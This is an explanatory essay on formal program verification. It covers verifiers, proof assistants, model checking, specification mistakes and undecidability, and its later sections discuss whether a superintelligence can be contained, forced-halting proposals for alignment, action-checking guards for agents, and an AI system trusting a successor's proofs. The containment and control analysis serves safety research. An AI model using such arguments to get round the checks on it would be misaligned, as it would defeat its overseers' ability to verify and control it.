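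Real conditions combine many such facts with "and", "or" and "not". The solver picks which basic facts to treat as true and which as false. Specialised procedures for arithmetic or arrays then check whether that choice is consistent. When it isn't, the solver records the contradiction so it never tries the same combination again.

The solver sometimes stops without an answer or runs out of time, because no method can decide every formula about whole numbers that multiplies unknowns together (a later section explains why). The programmer then adds an intermediate claim as a hint, or splits a procedure into smaller ones. A proof that worked before can fail after a harmless change, such as renaming a variable, because the solver searches in a different order.

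Other verifiers work the same way for existing languages. Verus checks programs in Rust, and SPARK checks programs in a restricted version of Ada, a language common in aircraft and railway systems. Dafny, Verus and SPARK handle pointers differently. In Dafny, the programmer lists the objects that each method may modify. Rust normally lets only one part of a program at a time change a piece of memory, which removes most cases of the two-pointer problem before Verus runs. SPARK excluded pointers for decades and now allows them under rules similar to Rust's. VeriFast, a tool for C and Java, uses separation logic for memory and an SMT solver for everything else. O'Hearn reports that its developers have verified device drivers with it.

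The weak point of these tools is how much code a user has to trust. A leading SMT solver is several hundred thousand lines long, and a bug could make it accept a false condition. Some solvers can output a proof for a smaller program to check, but the verifiers don't usually require this.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, checks proofs of any mathematical statement, including statements about programs. The user states a theorem and then gives commands called tactics, for example "use induction on the number of passes" or "solve this by arithmetic". Each tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

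The **kernel** is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof step and must itself be trusted. It implements only the basic rules of its logic, such as the rule that A together with "A implies B" gives B. A tactic may use any search method and may contain mistakes, but it can produce a theorem only by building a proof that the kernel accepts. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the smallest, has a few hundred lines of code, while Lean's has several thousand. Kernels have had bugs too, which a later section discusses.

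A proof assistant can also remove Hoare's rules from the trusted base. The user defines the language's operational semantics, as in the previous section, and proves each rule as a theorem about the machine's steps. A proof that uses the rules then relies only on the semantics, the specification and the kernel.

Writing a proof in a proof assistant such as Coq takes a lot of human work. In one of O'Hearn's examples, the proof for 134 lines of C from the security library OpenSSL took 2,832 lines of Coq, or about 21 for each line of C. But the user can prove stronger properties than an automatic verifier can usually handle, and can use any mathematics the proof needs.

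### Model checking

A model checker tests whether a program satisfies a property without using a proof or an invariant. It starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow in one step, then every state that can follow from those, and continues until no new ones appear. If none of these states violates the property, no run of the program can violate it.

In the earlier example, two processes each add 1 to q in two steps, a read and a write. The property to check is that q is 2 when both have finished. The four steps can occur in six orders, since each process must read before it writes. The checker finds 12 states, ignoring private copies of q that a process no longer needs. In one of these states, both processes have finished and q is 1. The checker returns the run that led there: the first process reads 0, the second reads 0, the first writes 1, and the second writes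 1. Engineers value these counterexamples highly because each one gives every step needed to reproduce the bug.

For liveness properties, the checker looks for a loop in the graph of states. If a run can return to an earlier state without the required event having happened, it can repeat the loop forever.

The number of states is the main limit on model checking. Ten variables of 32 bits each have 2^320 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^96. Model checkers reduce the work by using formulas that describe many states at once, treating equivalent orders of steps as one, or leaving details out of the model. Some translate the question "can this program fail within k steps?" into a formula for a solver. This finds many bugs, but it doesn't rule out later failures unless the program always stops within k steps. Engineers often check a simplified design instead of the code, for example with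 TLC, a checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+. The result applies to the program only if the programmers implemented the design faithfully.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on approximations instead of exact values. The French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977. In the simplest version, the analyser keeps an interval for each variable that contains every value the variable could have.

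Suppose the division program receives an x from 0 to 100 and a y from 1 to 10. Before the loop, r is between 0 and 100. Inside the loop, the test r ≥ y has succeeded, so r is between 1 and 100. The analyser then computes the interval for r − y, which runs from 1 − 10 = −9 to 100 − 1 = 99. Its result therefore allows r to be as low as −9 after the subtraction.

In fact r is never negative. The loop has just tested that r is at least y, so the smallest r and the largest y can't occur together. Separate intervals can't record this relation between the two variables, so if the specification requires r ≥ 0, the analyser raises a false alarm. An analyser that keeps inequalities between variables would record r ≥ y and prove that r − y ≥ 0, but would need more time and memory.

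The variable q shows another source of false alarms. Its interval grows from 0–0 to 0–1, 0–2 and so on with each pass. So that the analysis ends, the analyser eventually replaces such a growing interval with "0 or more". It then warns that q could overflow, although q can never exceed 100 here.

The analyser may include values that never occur, but it never leaves out one that does, so if it raises no alarm, the program is free of the errors it checks for. These are usually general errors such as overflow, division by zero or access to invalid memory. The analysis needs no annotations, which makes it practical for large programs, but someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. Some proofs about neural networks use the same interval arithmetic.

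Infer, a tool that O'Hearn and his colleagues brought to Facebook, uses separation logic to work out preconditions automatically. For the program `[x] := y; [y] := x`, it begins with an empty precondition. The first command needs a cell at x, so Infer adds one to the precondition. The second needs a separate cell at y, so Infer adds that too. The result is a complete specification: given two separate cells, the program makes them point to each other. Infer can do this for each procedure without looking at its callers, so when a program of millions of lines changes, it can analyse mainly the changed part. It proves weaker properties than the interactive tools do, mostly about memory use.

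### Why finding invariants is hard

Dijkstra concluded that designing an `if` command was fairly routine, but that a loop required "the invention" of an invariant and a decreasing quantity. An invariant must meet three competing requirements under the while rule. It must be weak enough to hold at the start, strong enough to imply the postcondition at the end, and exactly strong enough for each pass through the loop to preserve it. The statement "true" meets the first and third requirements for every loop but proves nothing. The division program's postcondition meets the second but usually fails at the start, when r is still 17.

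Even a fact that holds in every run may not be usable as an invariant. In the division program q never exceeds x, which is what the analyser needed to rule out an overflow. But the while rule covers every state in which q ≤ x, including those that no run reaches. In a state with q = x and r ≥ y, one more pass makes q larger than x, so the proof fails. To repair it, someone has to think of the equation x = q·y + r and add it to the invariant, along with q ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Then x is at least q + r, which is at least q + 1 when another pass is about to begin, so q ≤ x still holds after that pass.

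The invariant may also involve ideas that don't occur in the code. Reynolds's program for reversing a linked list moves cells from the front of one list to the front of another, changing one pointer at a time. Its invariant is that the remaining list, reversed and followed by the finished list, equals the reverse of the original, and that the two lists share no cells. If the original is 1, 2, 3, then after one pass the remaining list is 2, 3 and the finished list is 1. Reversing the remaining list and adding the finished list gives 3, 2, 1, which is the reverse of the original. The code contains only pointer assignments, so someone who understands what the loop is for has to supply the idea of reversal.

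In theory, programmers often don't have to invent a suitable invariant. Apt and Olderog describe one that works for partial correctness in any language of conditions that can express it: "if the loop runs from here and ends, the postcondition will be true". This satisfies the while rule, but it only restates what the programmer wants to prove, and someone still has to show that it holds at the start. The undecidability results in a later section imply that no algorithm can find a useful invariant for every program that has one. Automatic tools try common patterns, such as the intervals used in abstract interpretation, and fail when the loop needs a different one.

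Dijkstra advised choosing the invariant first and deriving the loop from it. To find the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers X and Y, he started with x = X and y = Y and decided to keep gcd(x, y) equal to gcd(X, Y), with x and y positive. Subtracting y from x doesn't change the greatest common divisor, and x stays positive if x > y. This gives the loop's first branch, with x + y as the decreasing quantity. On its own, this branch ensures only that x ≤ y when the loop stops. With a symmetric second branch, which subtracts x from y when y > x, the loop can stop only when x = y, and then x is the answer. The method works well for new programs, but it doesn't help verify old code whose author never wrote down an invariant.

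Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one. Once the invariant is written into the program, a verifier can derive the conditions and test them, and a sound verifier rejects any invariant that doesn't work. The proposal can come from an untrusted source, such as a random search or a language model, because a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

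## Why is it hard to prove even a short program does what was intended?

Four main problems can keep a proof from showing that a short program does what people intended. The specification may not describe what they want. The machine or its surroundings may not behave as the proof assumes. The proof may need an invariant that is false or that nobody has found. Or it may depend on mathematics that nobody can do yet. These problems often occur together. Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, found errors hard to classify because they pervade all programming activities.

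### Specifications that miss the intention

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines, with an informal argument that it was correct. The program rearranges a text into lines. The specification had three rules: a line may end only where the text has a blank or a newline, each line should be as full as possible, and no line may be longer than a fixed maximum.

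The program collects letters until it reads a blank or a newline, which marks the end of the word. If the word fits on the current line with a blank in front of it, the program prints the blank and the word. Otherwise it starts a new line and prints the word there. It stops only when a word is too long for any line.

Suppose a line can hold 10 characters and the text is "to be or not". The program prints a blank, then "to be or", and then waits for more input. This one run shows three faults:

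- **The output starts with a blank.** Burt Leavenworth pointed this out in a review in 1970. The blank also takes up room. On a line of eight characters, "to be or" would fit exactly, but the program moves "or" to the next line.
- **The program never stops.** Ralph London found this in 1971. He also corrected the program and gave a formal proof of his new version.
- **The last word is missing.** The program prints a word only after it has read the blank or newline that follows. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart reported this in 1975, along with other faults that London had missed.

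Running the program on an ordinary sentence would have revealed all three errors. The missing word is the most instructive because the specification doesn't define how a text ends. Someone who assumes that a blank or newline follows every word can prove that the program prints every word, and will miss the error.

Goodenough and Gerhart also wrote a longer and more careful specification in English. The French computer scientist Bertrand Meyer then used their text to show what goes wrong in such documents. Meyer (1985) listed seven "sins" of people who write specifications, and Naur's three rules are enough to illustrate several of them:

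- **Silence** is a feature of the problem that the text doesn't cover, such as the end of the input.
- **Contradiction** is two statements that can't both be met. If a word is longer than a line, the program must either break the word or exceed the maximum, and the rules forbid both.
- **Ambiguity** is a statement with more than one reading. "As full as possible" could mean that each line takes every word that still fits, or that the whole text uses as few lines as possible. With lines of five characters and the text "aa bb cc", the first reading allows only "aa bb" followed by "cc". The second also allows "aa" followed by "bb cc", because that takes two lines as well.

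Meyer's list also includes overspecification, where the text describes part of a possible solution instead of the problem. Adding detail to repair a vague specification is therefore risky, since the new sentences may exclude good programs or contradict the old ones.

Naur's three rules also don't require the output to contain the same words as the input, so a program that prints nothing would satisfy them.

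The same mistake is easy to make with sorting. The obvious requirement is that the output be in order, which a program can meet by always returning an empty list. The table shows how many requirements are needed to exclude every wrong answer for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Requirements so far | A wrong output they allow |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
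| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value as often as the input does | none |

The last requirement makes the output a **permutation** of the input, meaning the same items in a possibly different order. It implies the two requirements above it, so a specification of sorting needs only order and permutation. Without the permutation condition, a verifier can accept a program that always returns an empty list. The result would be a **vacuous proof**, which is correct but proves a statement too weak to establish the intended behaviour.

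Even order and permutation aren't always enough. Suppose a school sorts an alphabetical list of pupils by age. Most people would expect pupils of the same age to stay in alphabetical order, but a specification that requires only order and permutation allows them to come out in any order.

### Assumptions about the machine

Binary search finds a value in an ordered array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the value, then repeating this with what is left. Two variables, low and high, mark the part still to search. The line that finds the middle is usually

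`mid := (low + high) / 2`

The proof needs mid to lie between low and high, which is true of the average of any two whole numbers. Jon Bentley proved such a program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the program still contained a bug, which went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

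Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program searches a very large array from position 1,500,000,000 to position 1,600,000,000, and finds the middle by adding the two positions and halving the sum. The middle is at 1,550,000,000, but the sum is 3,100,000,000, which is too large, so the machine subtracts 2^32 and gets −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648. No array has a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C the result is unpredictable.

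A search of a whole array can fail in the same way. If the array has 1,600,000,001 elements and the value is at the end, the first middle is 800,000,000, so low becomes 800,000,001. On the next pass the sum of low and high is 2,400,000,001, which is too large.

Bentley's reasoning was correct for whole numbers without an upper limit. It would also have been correct for Java's integers if a precondition had limited the array to 2^30 elements, about a billion, because then low + high always fits. Arrays of that size were inconceivable in the 1980s, according to Bloch, which is also why tests didn't reveal the problem.

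One repair is to write `low + (high − low) / 2`. In the example, this adds half of 100,000,000 to 1,500,000,000, and no intermediate result is larger than `high`. Bloch first proposed a different repair for C, but it still added two signed integers before converting the sum. In 2008 a reader pointed out that overflow in such an addition is undefined behaviour in C, and Bloch corrected the repair.

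Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. His example supports this only partly, because Bentley had done both. A proof with the right semantics would have helped. Verifiers such as Verus and SPARK use a language's real integer types, and would have rejected the line without a proof that low + high fits in its type.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

The Needham–Schroeder protocol, published in 1978, lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner can read. Each also picks a nonce, a random number that nobody can guess. The core of the protocol has three messages:

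1. Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob could have read the first message, so when Alice gets her nonce back, she concludes that Bob is there. When Bob gets his nonce back, he concludes the same about Alice.

The British computer scientist Gavin Lowe found an attack seventeen years later. It works if Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is a legitimate user of the network but dishonest:

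1. Alice sends Charlie her nonce and her name, encrypted with Charlie's key.
2. Charlie encrypts the same contents with Bob's key and sends them to Bob, pretending to be Alice.
3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted with Alice's key. Charlie intercepts this message but can't read it.
4. Charlie passes it to Alice unchanged. It has the form she expects from Charlie.
5. Alice decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce to Charlie, encrypted with Charlie's key.
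6. Charlie can now read Bob's nonce, and sends it to Bob.

Bob then believes that he is talking to Alice, who never tried to contact him.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe gave a model checker two requirements. The checker confirmed the first, that Alice completes a session with Bob only if Bob took part. The second was that Bob completes a session with Alice only if Alice took part, and the checker found the run above, which violates it. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects Charlie's name there, so Charlie can no longer pass the message on as his own. The checker found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one Bob who each take part once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

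Researchers disagree about whether the original protocol was wrong. Lowe called an earlier published proof of it incorrect. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, points out that Needham and Schroeder assumed a weaker intruder, who can read, alter and forge messages on the network but isn't one of its users. Lowe's attack is impossible under that assumption, so the protocol did what its designers intended. However, their assumption doesn't suit the internet, where anyone can become a user, and later work has mostly adopted Lowe's stronger intruder.

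Most of the proofs also assume that the encryption is perfect, so that nobody without the key learns anything from a message. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) dropped this assumption and proved Lowe's repaired protocol secure when it uses standard encryption methods that have themselves been proved secure.

Paulson had a worse experience with another protocol, which distributes secret keys to a group. He proved it correct assuming it used encryption. To get around American export controls, the real version instead combined each key with a random-looking number using a simpler operation, exclusive-or, which Paulson left out because he had no way to reason about it. Any group member who cheated could obtain all the keys from a run of the real version.

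A model can also make the intruder too strong. Paulson describes published "attacks" in which someone puts two nonces into a field meant for one. A real computer would reject the message because two nonces take up twice as much space, but the models didn't include field sizes.

### False and missing invariants

TimSort is the default method for sorting objects in Java, and Android and Python use it too. It divides an array into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and merges them step by step. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs it still has to merge. A comment in the Java code stated the invariant that every length in this list is greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. Under this invariant, the lengths grow quickly towards the front, so even a huge array needs only a short list. The programmers reserved 40 places for the largest arrays.

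De Gouw and de Boer, who had already verified two simpler sorting programs, tried to prove TimSort correct and failed. In 2015, they and their colleagues reported that the invariant was false. After each new run, TimSort merges runs until the invariant holds for the last three lengths, but it doesn't check earlier ones. Suppose the list is 120, 80, 25, 20 and a run of length 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. Now 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and 45 is greater than 30, so TimSort stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which violates the invariant.

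The array still comes out in order in most cases, because merging works whatever the lengths are, but the list can become longer than the programmers expected. The researchers constructed an array of 67,108,864 elements for which TimSort needs 41 places in the list, and the program crashed. Java's developers had received an earlier report of this kind of crash and had increased the number of places for medium-sized arrays from 19 to 24 without finding the cause.

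The researchers repaired the method by making it check one more length, and Python's developers adopted this repair. Java's developers kept the old method and reserved more places for the list, based on the researchers' calculation of how long it could get. That calculation relied on a lemma, proved by hand, that two neighbouring lengths never break the invariant at the same time. The lemma is false, because if runs of length 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 arrive in that order, the list ends up as 109, 83, 56, 28, 27. 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28. (Java makes most runs at least 16 long, but the example also works with every length multiplied by 16.) Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found that Java's version could still fail while running.

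*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2019) used KeY, a verifier for Java, to produce a computer-checked proof that the repaired method always ends and never crashes. A program that left the array untouched would also have both properties, so they alone don't show that the method sorts.

A false invariant doesn't always mean the program is wrong. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) used the KeY verification tool to prove that Java's other main sorting method was correct, even though they found that one of the loop invariants in its comments was false. In both cases the programmers had written down what they believed about the loop, and nobody had checked it until someone attempted a proof.

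### Hard mathematics

For some loops, the specification is clear and the machine behaves as expected, but nobody knows how to complete the proof. This one starts with a positive whole number n:

`while n ≠ 1 do (if n is even then n := n / 2 else n := 3·n + 1)`

A short loop can take a positive integer n, halve it when it is even, replace it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, and stop when it reaches 1. Starting from 5, n becomes 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Partial correctness is easy to prove because the loop can stop only when n is 1, so the while rule gives the postcondition n = 1 with "true" as the invariant. Total correctness also requires a proof that the loop ends for every starting value, which is the unproven Collatz conjecture.

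In the division program, r got smaller on every pass. Here n can rise a long way before it falls. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10^21 without finding an exception, but nobody has found a quantity that provably decreases.

MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) describes an attempt to find such a proof automatically. Marijn Heule, Scott Aaronson and Emre Yolcu used automated reasoning methods, which are often good at proving that a process ends. They didn't succeed, and Aaronson called the result a "noble failure".

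The conjecture still appears to be open. ProofAtlas, a website that publishes mathematics done with AI, lists a proof, still under review, that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1, but describes the full conjecture as unsolved. On 1 December 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics network Mathstodon, suggested it as an example of an open conjecture that is easy to explain. A "disproof" passed the checks of the proof assistant Lean in July only because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The conjecture's status could change soon, since Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported in November that mathematicians had seen hundreds of long-standing problems solved since September, many of them with AI.

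On a real computer the question can be much easier. Suppose n is an unsigned 64-bit integer and the loop starts from 6,148,914,691,236,517,205. This number is odd, so the loop computes 3n + 1, which is exactly 2^64 and wraps around to 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the loop runs forever. With ordinary whole numbers, the same start reaches 2^64 and then halves down to 1. So the loop on this machine doesn't always end, whether or not the conjecture is true.

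A programmer who needs such a loop can make it stop after, say, a million steps. Termination is then trivial to prove, because the number of steps left always decreases. But the specification is weaker, since it has to allow the program to give up without an answer.

### Ways to check a specification

There are several ways to find mistakes in a specification. They work best before anyone starts the proof, because changing the specification can make the proof useless.

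An executable specification is code that accepts or rejects a program's answer. For Naur's problem, the code would take the original text and the program's output and check that both contain the same words in the same order, that no line is too long, and that the first word of each line would not have fitted on the line before. Given "to be or not" and the output of Naur's program, it would reject the output because "not" is missing.

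This checks the specification only on the examples someone tries. Some requirements, such as one about all future inputs, can't be run as code. And if the specification is a simple program that produces the answer, it may be too strict. A specification that fills each line with every word that fits would reject the line "aa" followed by the line "bb cc", even if the client would have been happy with it.

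A tester can check a specification by giving it wrong answers, as in the table for sorting, and seeing whether it rejects them. Another test is to put a deliberate mistake into a verified program and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't cover whatever the mistake changed. The tester should also check that at least one input satisfies the precondition, because otherwise every program meets the specification.

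A stronger test is to prove that the specification allows only one answer for each input. For division, suppose that both q, r and q′, r′ satisfy the postcondition for the same x and y. Then

(q − q′)·y = r′ − r.

The left side is a multiple of y. The right side lies strictly between −y and y, because both remainders are at least 0 and smaller than y. The only such multiple is 0, so the two answers are the same. This excludes every wrong answer, as long as the right answer is allowed. The phrase "as few lines as possible" fails the same test, so it is ambiguous.

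A specification can allow exactly one answer and still be wrong. For example, someone who wants numbers in ascending order might specify descending order by mistake.

**Independent restatement.** Two people can independently write formal specifications from the same description and then try to prove them equivalent. If the proof fails, the attempt may reveal an input on which the specifications differ, such as "aa bb cc", and the client can say which result is right. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) describes a version that takes less work because it needs only one formal specification. In a "formal picnic", someone writes the requirements in mathematics and then translates them back into ordinary language. The new text is usually more precise than the original, and people who can't read formulas can check it.

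Restating the specification doesn't help when everyone makes the same assumption. In the 1980s, two people specifying binary search would probably both have averaged low and high without considering that the sum could overflow. They could have found the problem by listing what the proof assumes about the machine, but such a list helps only if people read it. Needham and Schroeder stated their assumptions about the intruder at the start of their paper, but according to Paulson, almost nobody seems to have noticed.

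## What do undecidability and incompleteness rule out?

Two results from the 1930s limit every method of verification. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no system of axioms whose proofs a machine can check can prove every truth about whole numbers without also proving something false. Both results concern what one method can do for all programs or all statements. Some writers have used them to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system, but that claim is about particular programs, so it needs further assumptions.

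### The halting theorem

According to the theorem, there is no program H that, given the text of any program P and any input i, always ends and correctly reports whether P ends on i. The theorem assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need, like those in the small language, whose whole numbers are unlimited.

If H existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P ends when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that P ends, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that D ends, and stops if H reports that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

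Confirming that a program P halts on input i is the easy half of the task. A checker can run P on i and report "yes" when P ends. This answer is always correct, but if P runs forever, the checker never answers.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

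The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be impossible. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it divides correctly for all x ≥ 0 and y > 0. To find out whether P ends on i, write a new program T:

`run P on i and ignore the result; then divide x by y`

T divides correctly if P ends on i, and never reaches the division if P runs forever. The checker's result for T therefore also determines whether P ends on i, which the halting theorem rules out.

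The argument also works for a different property if we replace the division with any program that has that property, provided that a program that never ends lacks it. If a program that never ends has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also doesn't cover whether a program ends on a given input within 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running it for up to 1,000 steps.

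### What a verifier can still do

By Rice's theorem, a verifier that always terminates must either accept some incorrect programs or reject some correct ones. A sound verifier rejects some correct ones, which is why abstract interpretation raises false alarms. An SMT-based verifier may instead time out.

If a proof system proves only true statements and a program can check its proofs, then even with unlimited time it can't prove every true statement of the form "P never ends on input i". If it could, a program could decide halting, which is impossible, by running P on i while going through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually either P would end or a proof would turn up. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A stronger system of this kind may prove a statement that the first can't, but there will be other true statements it can't prove.

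These results don't rule out proving a particular program correct. The division program has a three-step proof, even though no algorithm can decide correctness for all programs. Someone still has to find such a proof, but checking a finished one always terminates.

### Hoare's rules and the truths of arithmetic

Hoare's rules can't prove even {true} `x := 0` {x ≠ 1} on their own, as Apt and Olderog point out. The assignment rule gives the precondition 0 ≠ 1, which has to be proved from the axioms of arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent, checkable set of axioms proves every true statement of arithmetic.

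*Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) shows that if every true statement about the data can be assumed, then every true claim of partial correctness about a program in the small language has a proof. This property, called relative completeness, means that the rules for assignments, sequences, branches and loops need no additions, and that any remaining gap is in the mathematics of the data.

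The theorem's one condition is that the language of preconditions and postconditions can describe the states a program can reach. Suppose this language has addition but not multiplication. A program computes p by adding up x copies of y, then s by adding up y copies of x. The postcondition p = s is true whenever x and y are at least 0, but the proof needs a statement between the two halves that p = x·y, which this language cannot express. Adding multiplication to the language solves this, because preconditions and postconditions can then encode a program's entire run as a single number. However, no algorithm can decide which statements in the richer language are true, while one exists for the language with only addition.

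Cook's original proof also contained a mistake about semantics. His definition gave a new local variable the value that the previous one had left behind. A program could therefore set x to 1 in one block and read 1 from a new variable in the next, but the rules couldn't prove that it would. Cook published a correction in 1981.

### Finite systems

A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs for 2^n steps without outside input and hasn't stopped, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, but this method is useless in practice because there are too many states, a problem that also limits model checking.

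Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one. But checking whether a machine with n bits of memory halts takes only about twice that memory, n bits for a copy of the machine's state and n for a step counter, although the check can take impossibly long. A proof can avoid this by covering many states at once. For example, a single proof that a + a is even covers all 2^64 values of a 64-bit integer a.

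A single call to a neural network is also finite, because it performs a limited number of operations on an input of limited size. A language model that reads 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 possible inputs. In principle, someone could check them all. A later section covers what can be checked in practice.

An agent is a program that calls a network repeatedly and lets it use tools. If the agent can write files, run code and read the results with no fixed limit on time or memory, it can carry out any computation, and questions about what it will eventually do can be as hard as the halting problem. Limiting its steps, memory and input size makes it finite.

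### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used a reduction from the halting problem to show that no program can always decide whether another program would harm people, even given a description of the state of the world. For a program P and input i, they constructed a program that runs P on i and then does something harmful. This program harms people exactly if P halts on i, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

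This proves that no checker works for all programs. The argument applies this result to a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, by assuming that it must be able to simulate any program on any input and that at least one operation available to it harms people.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that a limit on checking all programs need not apply to a particular program. CSER compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepted that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

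Even for a system that does run arbitrary programs, the conclusion is too strong. A web browser runs code from any website, and no algorithm can decide whether any given program will halt. The browser can still protect the user's files by giving the code no operation that reads them. A guard that checks each action just before it happens doesn't have to predict the whole computation, but it does have to recognise harmful actions. This is easy if the harm is deleting a file outside a given directory, and very hard if it is harming people. The theorem assumes a precise definition of harm, so it doesn't cover this difficulty.

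Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded that a harm checker will at best have a small but positive error rate. However, a sound checker errs only by refusing harmless programs.

The busy beaver problem shows how hard it is to tell whether even tiny programs stop. The problem is to find which of the simple machines with n internal states writes the most symbols on an empty tape before it stops. No algorithm can do this for every n. Nobody used to know whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and checked the proof in Rocq. The collaboration proved that any five-state machine that stops when started on an empty tape does so within 47,176,870 steps.

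### Accepting only systems that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, by which they mean that all its outputs pass a given test. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a similar proposal in 2023. Rice's theorem allows this approach, because a developer can reject any system that comes without a proof.

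Their simplest design runs the test on each output of a network and replaces any failing output with a preset one that passes. The combined system then meets the test whatever the network computes. But this works only if the network finishes, since otherwise there is no output to check. They therefore want every system to have a forced stop, such as a step counter. Language models already stop after a set number of tokens, but an agent that calls one in a loop may run forever.

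Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This requires a limit on input length too. For example, a program that takes a number n, runs another program P for n steps and reports whether P has ended by then always halts, but deciding whether it will report "yes" for some n is the halting problem. If inputs have at most L bits, one can in principle check all 2^L of them, though Melo and colleagues admit that this is intractable.

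The design also needs a harmless output to fall back on. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a system landing an aircraft may have no output that is safe in every situation. The paper leaves the hardest part, writing the test, to others.

### Questions about the system itself

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, an AI system can't be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

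In the simplest case, the AI system A always ends and always gives the same answer to the same question. The program G consults A about G itself:

`if A answers "G ends" then loop forever else stop`

If A answered "G ends", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. So if A is safe, it never gives this answer, and G ends. A person who trusts A can conclude from this argument that G ends, but A can't output that answer.

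A limit on running time doesn't help. For any number of steps T, one can construct a program that runs for longer than T steps if A is safe. The proof of this is short, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

The result follows from the definitions, but it shows little about how people's abilities compare with machines'. If G were written to do the opposite of whatever Alice predicted, Alice could never predict it correctly, while Bob could. A second AI system could also give the right answer about G, though it would fail on a similar program written about itself. A verifier loses very little by rejecting G. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

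The human argument assumes that A is safe. If A used the same assumption, it could derive that G ends and would give that answer, which would make the assumption false.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

The same problem arises when an AI system builds its successor. Suppose both systems use the same logic T, and each takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The first system must establish in advance that its successor's actions will be safe. It can't inspect proofs that the successor hasn't found yet, so it needs a general principle that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

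Let T be any system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and has checkable proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why T can't supply the general principle that every statement T proves is true. T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T also proves.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves this way. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".

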